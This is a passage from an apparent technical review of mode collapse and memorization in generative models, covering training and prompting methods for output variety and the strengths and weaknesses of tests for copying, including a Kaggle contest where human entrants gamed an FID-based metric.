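| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

GX-Chen and colleagues say MARA improves diversity without reducing quality. Here it improved variety in wording but not in meaning, as one might expect from a method that equalizes strings. The reverse KL version's gain in distinct kinds of answer is within the margin of error.

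They also tested MARA on a model that designs drug molecules by writing them as text. Across two tasks and two quality thresholds, the model produced 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules with MARA than with the usual reward. The number of broadly different structures stayed about the same or fell slightly. A molecule counted as unique if it differed from the others in the same run, even if it matched one in the training data.

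### Changing the penalty

The simplest change is a stronger KL penalty. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) tested this on problems with several checkable solutions, such as graph colouring. They measured variety as the chance that two correct answers use different solutions. A stronger penalty preserved more variety, but the model solved fewer problems. The penalty also can't add solutions that the reference model lacks. On average, the researchers' own method solved more problems at the same level of variety, but the penalty did better on two kinds of problem where the starting model was already varied.

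Preference matching, the method of Xiao and colleagues, drops the reference model and rewards improbable answers instead:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(y)-\log\pi(y)\right]$$

The best generator for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\exp(R(y))$. If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, the model outputs apples 70% of the time, however strongly the reference model favoured oranges. A smaller weight on the second term would exaggerate the majority's preference, as with the KL penalty.

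Without a reference model, preference matching can also give too much probability to nonsense. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ strings of 20 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Each would have to score about 230 points below a good answer to keep their combined probability from exceeding that answer's. Developers therefore have to restrict the bonus to fluent text. Preference matching sets how often the model gives each answer, but it doesn't make any of the answers new.

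For reasoning problems, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, add a distribution-matching term to GRPO. For each group of $G$ sampled solutions, the program calculates two sets of shares and penalizes the difference:

$$L=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(p_i-q_i)^2,\qquad p_i\propto e^{r_i/\alpha},\qquad q_i\propto e^{\ell_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the solution's reward, $\ell_i$ is its average log-probability per token, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the target favours high rewards. At $\alpha=1$, solutions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 should get shares of 43%, 39% and 18%.

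Averaging per token makes this constraint weak. Suppose two 400-token solutions earn the same reward, and the model gives tokens a typical probability of 0.9 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Their shares are 53% and 47%, close to the even split the target requires, even though the model is about $3\times10^{20}$ times as likely to write the first solution as the second.

The method improved quality. On hard optimization problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, its solutions reached 43.9% of the quality of those from a good conventional algorithm, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. A version with pictures scored 43.1% against 38.4%, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the model kept exploring, but these figures don't directly measure variety, let alone novelty. During training, the model's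 outputs had lower entropy than with GRPO, meaning they were less random. The researchers call this "structured diversity", but a count of different solutions would be better evidence of variety.

### Rewarding difference

Developers can also reward an answer for being unlike the others. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) samples several answers to a prompt, then trains the model to prefer a rare, high-quality one to a common, low-quality one. DARLING uses reinforcement learning and multiplies each answer's quality by its difference from the rest, so an answer needs both to get a high reward. DQO scores the whole group of answers for variety and gives every answer the same bonus, even one that repeats another.

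*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which trains one model to behave differently under numbered roles. The program takes these steps for each prompt:

1. It scores five answers from the original model and uses them to set a quality threshold.
2. It generates six new answers, each with an instruction such as "You are role 3".
3. It rewards each answer for quality, and adds a bonus for difference only if the answer passes the threshold.
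4. It subtracts points for excessive length, switching languages or mentioning the role.

Each answer's bonus depends on its distance from the most similar other answer. If five of the six answers are the same joke, only the sixth gets a bonus. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B without written reasoning. Variety is the average difference in meaning between answers to open-ended requests, and accuracy is the average over seven standard benchmarks.

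| Training | Variety | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, on the same data | 0.20 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.27 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.48 | 73.2% |

Part of MoDA's gain comes from the role instructions. MoDA's variety was 77% higher than that of the original model given the same instructions. If that comparison used the same requests, role instructions alone produced a variety of about 0.27, as much as DivPO. The reward for difference also matters, because training with the quality reward alone left the model less varied than the original model with role instructions. Training with only the reward for difference made the answers very varied but useless.

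MoDA sometimes lowers quality. With written reasoning turned on, variety on NoveltyBench rose from 0.26 to 0.80, but the quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.4. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90.3% to 83.9%, although the average over the seven benchmarks rose slightly. A user who wants one ordinary answer can leave out the role.

None of the evaluation prompts were in MoDA's training data, but the answers were not necessarily new. When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles of the trained model gave six different titles, all of them existing books. Four of the titles contained "night" (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*).

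### Changing what the model trains on

Reinforcement learning with equal rewards can lose a correct solution by chance. d'Aliberti and colleagues counter this by storing one example of each distinct correct solution that the model finds. In addition to the usual updates, the model trains on all the stored solutions to a problem with equal weight. For a set $B$ of stored examples, the extra loss is

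$$L_{\text{replay}}=-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{e\in B}\frac{\log\pi(e)}{|e|}$$

where $|e|$ is the example's length. Replay raised both the share of problems solved and the variety of solutions on average, across three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. On the harder graph-colouring problems, the effective number of solutions rose from 1.04 to 1.55 with one training algorithm and from 1.13 to 1.48 with another. Methods that reward rare or varied answers helped on some kinds of problem but not consistently.

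Replay requires extra training updates and a program that can recognize when two solutions differ, which nobody has for stories. It can preserve only solutions the model has already found. The researchers tested it on new problems, so the model wasn't reciting stored answers. But replay trains the model directly on particular texts, which is how models memorized preference data in Pappu and colleagues' experiments. Nobody has yet checked whether replay makes the stored solutions easier to extract.

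In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) start earlier, in pretraining. Another language model tags each passage of the training text with its topic, setting, characters and so on, and the new model learns to write the tags before the passage. Fine-tuning also uses tagged example answers but ignores errors in predicting the tags. The model therefore learns how to answer given the tags, while the way it chooses tags stays close to what it learned in pretraining. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes tags, such as a location in Baghdad, and then a story that fits them.

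The researchers measured the entropy of story features such as setting, genre and the main character's name. A base model with 2.5 billion parameters scored 8.56. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 6.88, while fine-tuning with tags gave 8.30, closing about 85% of the gap. When the model wrote the story without the tags, it scored only 7.01. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was 62.3% with tags and 62.4% without.

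The method also made the variety of the model's outputs depend less on the variety of the fine-tuning data. On sets of about 200,000 synthetic stories, models with ordinary fine-tuning wrote about fewer topics when the data covered fewer topics, while models fine-tuned with tags kept much more variety.

The main drawback is that developers have to label the pretraining data and train the model from scratch. Adding tags only during fine-tuning recovered much less variety. The largest model was small, and the experiments didn't include preference training, so they don't show whether the tags would still keep outputs varied after training with a judge that rewards familiar stories. Springer and colleagues measured variety but not overlap with the pretraining text. Testing for copying would be especially useful because the method deliberately preserves what the model learned from that text.

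### Asking for several answers

Prompting takes much less computation than training. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose, a user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of one joke. The user can also ask for unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 0.10. The idea is that a model with little variety gives its most typical response to any request. When the request is for a distribution, that response is a varied set rather than one familiar joke.

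In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those produced by asking for one answer at a time. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, and human ratings improved by 25.7%. More capable models benefited more. Asking for too many answers at once lowered their quality, so the researchers usually spread them over several requests.

In another test, they asked for US states. Ordinary prompts mostly produced a few, such as California and Texas. The probabilities from verbalized sampling, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. The method clearly increased variety, but reproducing the frequencies in web text is almost the opposite of novelty.

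Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested whether the probabilities add anything to a plain request for a list. They scored each set of answers by dividing the total quality of its distinct answers by the best possible total. The table gives the scores for 200 answers to open-ended questions, for two wordings of the request.

| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
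| Plain list | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| Plain list with probabilities | 23.8% | 19.6% |
| List in the format of verbalized sampling | 24.6% | 16.9% |
| The same format with probabilities | 25.5% | 17.5% |

Adding probabilities lowered the score with the first wording and raised it slightly with the second. The plain list did best with both models. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues, who reported that verbalized sampling beat ordinary lists and argued that the probabilities were the key. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues typically asked for five answers at a time and measured how much they differed in meaning, while Liu and colleagues asked for as many answers as possible and counted only distinct ones, weighted by quality.

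Both studies found that asking for several answers at once gives more variety than repeatedly asking for one. This is better supported than also asking for probabilities, which is optional. In tests by Liu and colleagues, asking a randomly chosen model for a list instead of single answers raised the number of distinct answers out of 50 from 14 to 28, but average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale. Answers later in a list were worse, and answers in lists were also shorter.

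Switching between models can also help, even though Jiang and colleagues reported that models are similar to one another. On a set of real user requests, the best single model scored 23.8%. Choosing the best of 18 models for each request, with hindsight, gave 33.0%, and a small program that predicted the best model in advance reached 26.3%.

### What prompting leaves out

Better prompts recover only some of the lost variety. Springer and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Asking the tuned models for several stories at once, or having them brainstorm ideas first, made their output more varied, but still less varied than the base models'. In the Olmo 3 experiments, skipping the written reasoning didn't generally restore variety either. Part of the collapse therefore lies in the model's weights rather than in the prompt.

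This is consistent with the results for verbalized sampling, which recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. The trained model still contains much of the variety that an ordinary prompt fails to bring out, but prompting can't recover all of it.

Sampling more answers to the same prompt helps even less. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a set of programming problems that had several hundred valid solutions on average, and drew 512 answers to each. The answers to each problem included only one to four of the valid solutions.

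Raising a model's temperature setting makes unlikely words more likely, whether they lead to good answers or bad ones. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 14 language models and found that both kinds of words are mixed together far down the model's ranking. Excluding low-ranked words therefore removes good ones along with the bad, and the losses multiply. If each cut keeps 90% of the good continuations, about 0.5% remain after 50 words. A new prompt avoids this limit because it changes the ranking itself.

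## Tests that detect copying and lost variety

The most common scores for image generators can't detect copying, and some reward it. Gulrajani and colleagues compared a trained GAN with a program that only outputs training images from CIFAR-10.

| Score | Trained GAN | Reciting the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID against test images (lower is better) | 38.6 | 5.63 |
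| New critic against test images (lower is better) | 12.9 | 14.7 |
| New critic against training images (lower is better) | 12.8 | 0.0002 |

A developer who relied on either of the first two scores would choose the reciter, even with test images that neither generator trained on. Only the critic, a network trained to tell generated images from real ones, gave the GAN the better score on test images. *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026) reports the same problem with FID on brain scans, where the score improved as the share of copies rose.

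### Why detecting copying takes many samples

A small sample from a generator that copies a large training set usually contains no repeats, so a test that uses few outputs can't detect the copying. Gulrajani and colleagues show more generally that a generator with about $m^2$ stored outputs can pass a test that needs only $m$ outputs. For example, a generator with about 40,000 stored outputs can pass a test that needs 200.

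A test can miss lost variety even with a large sample. FID typically uses 50,000 images but reduces them to the mean and covariance of their features, which far fewer images can approximate. The Inception Score measures variety only through the classifier's labels. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2020), in *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models*, point out that one picture per class can therefore score as well as the whole training set.

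The critic works like a GAN's discriminator, but it starts from scratch after the generator has finished training. It learns to separate held-out real images from about 25 million outputs, and the score measures how well it does this. If the generator has only 50,000 different images, the critic sees each one hundreds of times and can learn to recognize it. Gulrajani and colleagues calculated how many small ImageNet photographs a generator would have to memorize to beat a well-trained GAN on each test.

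| Test | Outputs used | Images to memorize |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | 50,000 | 32 |
| FID | 50,000 | 1,024 |
| Small critic | 25 million | 32,768 |
| Full-sized critic | 25 million | over 1 million |

Critics may be biased toward GANs. On CIFAR-10, two generators that weren't GANs scored 16.2 and 18.1, worse than reciting the training set. The researchers suspect that this bias arises because GANs train against a network similar to the critic, so the GAN's advantage over the reciter may partly reflect it. Scores also depend on the critic's design and on software versions, so results from different studies are hard to compare.

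Thanh-Tung and Tran showed that noise can also fool a critic. Their generator picked a stored handwritten digit at random and added fresh noise to every pixel. With only 1,000 stored digits and heavy noise, it scored much better than a generator that reproduced all 60,000 training digits without noise. No noisy picture occurred twice, so the critic couldn't learn individual pictures. Their critic was a small network, and a larger one might have done better.

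A proposed fix is to generate 60,000 outputs once and train the critic only on those, so that noise worsens the score, as it should. Both procedures gave similar scores on real GANs, so the loophole probably matters more for deliberate cheating than for ordinary GANs. The fix also removes most of the extra samples that made the critic sensitive to copying.

### Distance from the training set

A critic's score doesn't show which outputs are copies. Researchers often place generated images beside their nearest training images, but every image has a nearest neighbour, so the test by Meehan and colleagues uses held-out images for comparison. It converts all images to features in which distance reflects visual similarity. It then pairs every generated image with every held-out one and counts how often the generated image is the farther of the two from the training set.

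If the held-out distances are 4, 6 and 9 and the generated ones are 1, 3 and 7, the generated image is farther in two of the nine comparisons, well below the half expected without copying. With 1,000 images of each kind, a share of 45% is 3.9 standard deviations below one half. With 10,000 of each, the same share is 12 standard deviations below. The number of standard deviations therefore measures the strength of the evidence for copying, not the amount of copying.

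Meehan and colleagues also group the images into clusters and average the results, so that poor outputs in one cluster don't hide copies in another. This takes many held-out images, and for BigGAN they had 50 per class, enough for only three clusters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a generator could copy in regions that the clustering method can't isolate.

The authenticity test of Alaa and colleagues needs no held-out data. It finds the training example nearest to an output and counts the output as a copy if it is closer to that example than any other training example is. If the training examples are at 0, 1 and 5, an output at 2.2 is authentic, because it is 1.2 away from the example at 1, whose nearest neighbour in the training set is 1 away. An output at 8 counts as a copy of the example at 5, because it is 3 away from that example, whose nearest neighbour is 4 away.

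Because the test judges each output separately, developers can discard the ones that fail. Alaa and colleagues applied it to the entries in a 2020 contest to generate realistic intensive-care records. The winner had simply added noise to real records, and its entry was among the least authentic of the 16.

However, even a new real example fails the test whenever it and its nearest training example are each other's nearest neighbours. In a large, smooth dataset, this happens to about two thirds of new examples if the data have one dimension and about half if they have many, so a perfect generator would score only about 33% to 50%. Alaa and colleagues interpret a score of 40% as meaning that 60% of patients may have had personal information exposed, but records of new patients unrelated to the training data could score about the same.

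### Checking the tests against known copies

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) compared these tests with a direct search for copies. The search covered 100,000 images from each of 41 generators and used a calibrated distance, which accounts for how close an output is to other training images as well as to the nearest one. It found clear pixel-level copies only on CIFAR-10. Authenticity didn't separate the generators that copied more from those that copied less, and the test by Meehan and colleagues did so only roughly.

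The researchers then replaced the training set with test images the generators had never trained on. Neither score changed much, so both mainly measured something other than copying. The researchers suggest that authenticity responds to image quality and the other test to narrowed variety. That is plausible, because a generator that makes only very typical dogs will produce images close to those in any collection of dogs. *Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Score-based Diffusion in Latent Space* (2023) found a related problem in tables of data, where authenticity usually fell when the generator covered more of the real examples, and the sum of the authenticity and coverage scores stayed nearly constant.

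This weakens some earlier evidence of copying. Meehan and colleagues found that BigGAN's images were closer to the training set than real photographs were, until they turned the variety setting almost to its maximum. Limited variety could explain much of that result. Bai, Hsieh and colleagues used the same test to compare GANs on CIFAR-10, so the same caution applies to their comparison.

It helps to reverse the comparison and measure how far training images and held-out images are from their nearest generated image. Narrow variety increases both distances, whereas copying reduces only the distance from the training images. But even this version didn't track the number of copies well. The 2023 study therefore recommends searching for the copies themselves with the calibrated distance, although this takes a lot of work and tuning. It also warns that its own search could have missed images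 assembled from parts of several training images.

Pixel distance can miss cropped or filtered copies, so other researchers use networks trained to recognize an image after it has been edited. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) describes a common score based on one such network, SSCD. The score is the 95th percentile of the similarities between the features of real and generated images. If 3% of the outputs are perfect copies, this percentile can miss all of them, so developers should also check the highest individual similarities. Some detectors still have trouble with edited copies. The 2026 method for brain scans was nearly perfect at recognizing copies with added noise or altered brightness, but its accuracy fell as low as about 0.72 after geometric changes (guessing scores 0.5).

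### Counting repeats

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, proposed a test for lost variety based on the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. A program generates a batch of images and flags the 20 most similar pairs, and a person checks whether any are duplicates. If a generator has $N$ equally likely images, the chance of a duplicate among $s$ outputs is about

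$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{s^2}{2N}\right)$$

For one GAN trained on celebrity faces, batches of about 400 contained a duplicate at least half the time. Setting the probability in the formula to one half gives $N=400^2/(2\ln 2)$, or about 115,000 images. That is fewer than the 200,000 photographs in the training set and far fewer than the number of possible faces. Another GAN needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates that often, which suggests about 720,000 images.

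Variety can differ a lot between classes. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 needed batches of 500 to produce duplicate birds but only 50 to produce duplicate cars, which suggests it could generate about 180,000 distinct birds and 1,800 distinct cars. The duplicates looked quite different from their nearest training images, so this is evidence of mode collapse without copying. A generator that reproduced 50,000 training images with equal probability would also produce duplicates, in batches of about 260, so the comparison with training images is needed to tell copying from mode collapse.

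The estimate assumes that all images are equally likely. If a generator produces one image 10% of the time and never repeats any other, a batch of 20 has a 61% chance of containing a duplicate, and the formula greatly underestimates how many different images the generator can produce. The low estimate is still a useful warning, since such a generator does repeat itself too often. The test works badly on blurry images, because people can't tell whether two of them show the same face.

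### Measuring variety

A simple measure of variety is the average difference between pairs of outputs. For text, the difference is usually the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The measure becomes less sensitive as variety grows. If the outputs divide evenly into $k$ unrelated kinds, the average difference is $1-1/k$, which is 0.9 for 10 kinds and 0.99 for 100.

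The Vendi score would be 10 and 100 in these cases. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start with a table $K$ of the similarities between $n$ outputs, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The score is

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

where $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$. For two outputs with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the score is 1.38, so the pair has little more variety than a single output. If the two are unrelated, the score is 2.

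In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), people judged how varied sets of proposals were. The Vendi score matched the majority judgment 87% of the time, more often than the other automatic measures. All the proposals were coherent and on topic, which matters because the score doesn't measure quality, and random strings of words could score very well.

The choice of embedding also affects the score, so *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares systems only under the same embedding model. It also calculates the score separately for each prompt. Pooling can reverse the result. In the 2023 comparison of metrics, strong guidance clearly reduced an image generator's variety within each class, but the score for all classes together usually rose because it mostly measured differences between classes. Counting classes can also miss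 a loss of variety. Friedman and Dieng found that GANs can cover every class in a dataset and still be less varied than the data.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score with versions that weight common and rare outputs differently. Suppose half of a model's 100 jokes are the same joke and the other 50 are all unrelated. The standard score is about 14. A version that gives more weight to rare outputs gives about 48, and the version most sensitive to duplicates gives 2. The paper recommends the version most sensitive to duplicates for detecting both memorization and duplication. But no version compares outputs with the training set, so a model that reproduced 100 unrelated training jokes would get a perfect score on every version.

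Counting distinct answers is easier to interpret. For a problem with checkable solutions, a program can count the different correct ones. For open-ended requests, the benchmark NoveltyBench uses a classifier trained on human judgments of whether two answers are functionally equivalent. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) explains that the benchmark groups equivalent answers and counts the groups. A model whose ten answers split five and five between two groups gets the same count as one whose answers split nine and one, even though the second model nearly always gives the same answer.

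Different measures can give conflicting results for the same model. In the Olmo 3 experiments, Karouzos and colleagues also used a network that estimates whether two answers contradict each other. On contested questions, the Think line lost 78% of its variety as measured by embeddings, but its answers still contradicted each other more than they agreed. Opposite opinions, such as "the tax is fair" and "the tax is unfair", can have similar embeddings. The researchers couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of views or just inconsistency.

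*Position* (2025) ran simple sanity checks on the existing measures of quality and variety for generative models, and every measure failed many of the checks. Developers should therefore use several measures and also inspect the outputs directly.

### Which tests detect which failures

A test that scores outputs one at a time, as a basic GAN's discriminator does, can't reveal mode collapse because it never compares them with one another. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output variety fell by a factor of 6.5.

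The table shows whether each test should flag each of four generators, given plenty of samples and suitable features. The first generator reproduces every training example equally often, the second repeats one new output, the third makes varied nonsense that the judge scores highly, and the fourth makes good, new and varied outputs.

| Test | Recites training set | Repeats one new output | Varied nonsense | Good, new and varied |
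|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the judge | No | No | No | No |
| FID | No | Yes | Usually | No |
| New critic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Distance compared with held-out data | Yes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Authenticity | Yes | Sometimes | No | Often |
| Copy-detection features | Yes | No | No | No |
| Birthday test | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Vendi score | No | Yes | No | No |
| Distinct valid answers | No | Yes | Yes | No |

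A developer could combine copy-detection features with a count of distinct valid answers to rule out all three failures. Stories and pictures have no checkable answer, so people or another model would have to judge which outputs are valid.

### When the test becomes a target

A test becomes less reliable once someone optimizes for it. Gulrajani and colleagues cite an experiment by Barratt and Sharma, who optimized images directly for the Inception Score. The images got extremely high scores but looked like noise. Measures of variety have the same weakness. For example, DRIFT trained on DreamSim, so DreamSim is a less reliable test of the variety in DRIFT's outputs.

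The Kaggle contest that Bai and colleagues organized put a copying test under this kind of pressure. Over two months, it received more than 11,000 submissions, some of them from the memorization GAN. The organizers expected cheating, so they multiplied FID by a penalty for closeness to the training images:

$$\mathrm{MiFID}=m_\tau\cdot\mathrm{FID},\qquad m_\tau=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{s+\epsilon} & \text{if } s<\tau\\[4pt] 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

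To calculate $s$, the program finds the training image with the most similar features to each generated image, subtracts that similarity from 1, and averages the results. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If $s$ is 0.1 and falls below the threshold $\tau$, a submission with an FID of 20 gets a score of 200, where lower is better. Because $s$ is an average, a submission can contain many exact copies and still avoid the penalty. If half the images are exact copies and the rest are at a distance of 0.5, $s$ is 0.25, and a threshold of 0.2 would impose no penalty.

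During the contest, teams received a public score based on features from the Inception network. The final ranking used a second network, NASNet, and additional dog photographs, and the organizers kept both secret. They chose NASNet because it best separated some submissions they had roughly labelled as honest or copied. They also set the final threshold after submissions had closed, so nobody could tune an entry to stay just above it.

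The organizers then read the code of the 1,000 best submissions. Some entrants had submitted the training photographs unchanged, or had cropped them, blended them or added noise. Others had trained a network to turn each input in a list into one training photograph. More subtly, some had passed the photographs through a network that compressed and reconstructed them, which changed them slightly to avoid the penalty. Teams that the formula had penalized wrongly could appeal. The formula cut the time needed for manual review to about a fifth.

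The hidden network made the test harder to game, but the ranking depended on the choice of judge. FID rankings from the two networks had an overall correlation of 0.93. However, the 500 best honest submissions moved by an average of 95 places when the network changed, and only one entry was in the top five under both.
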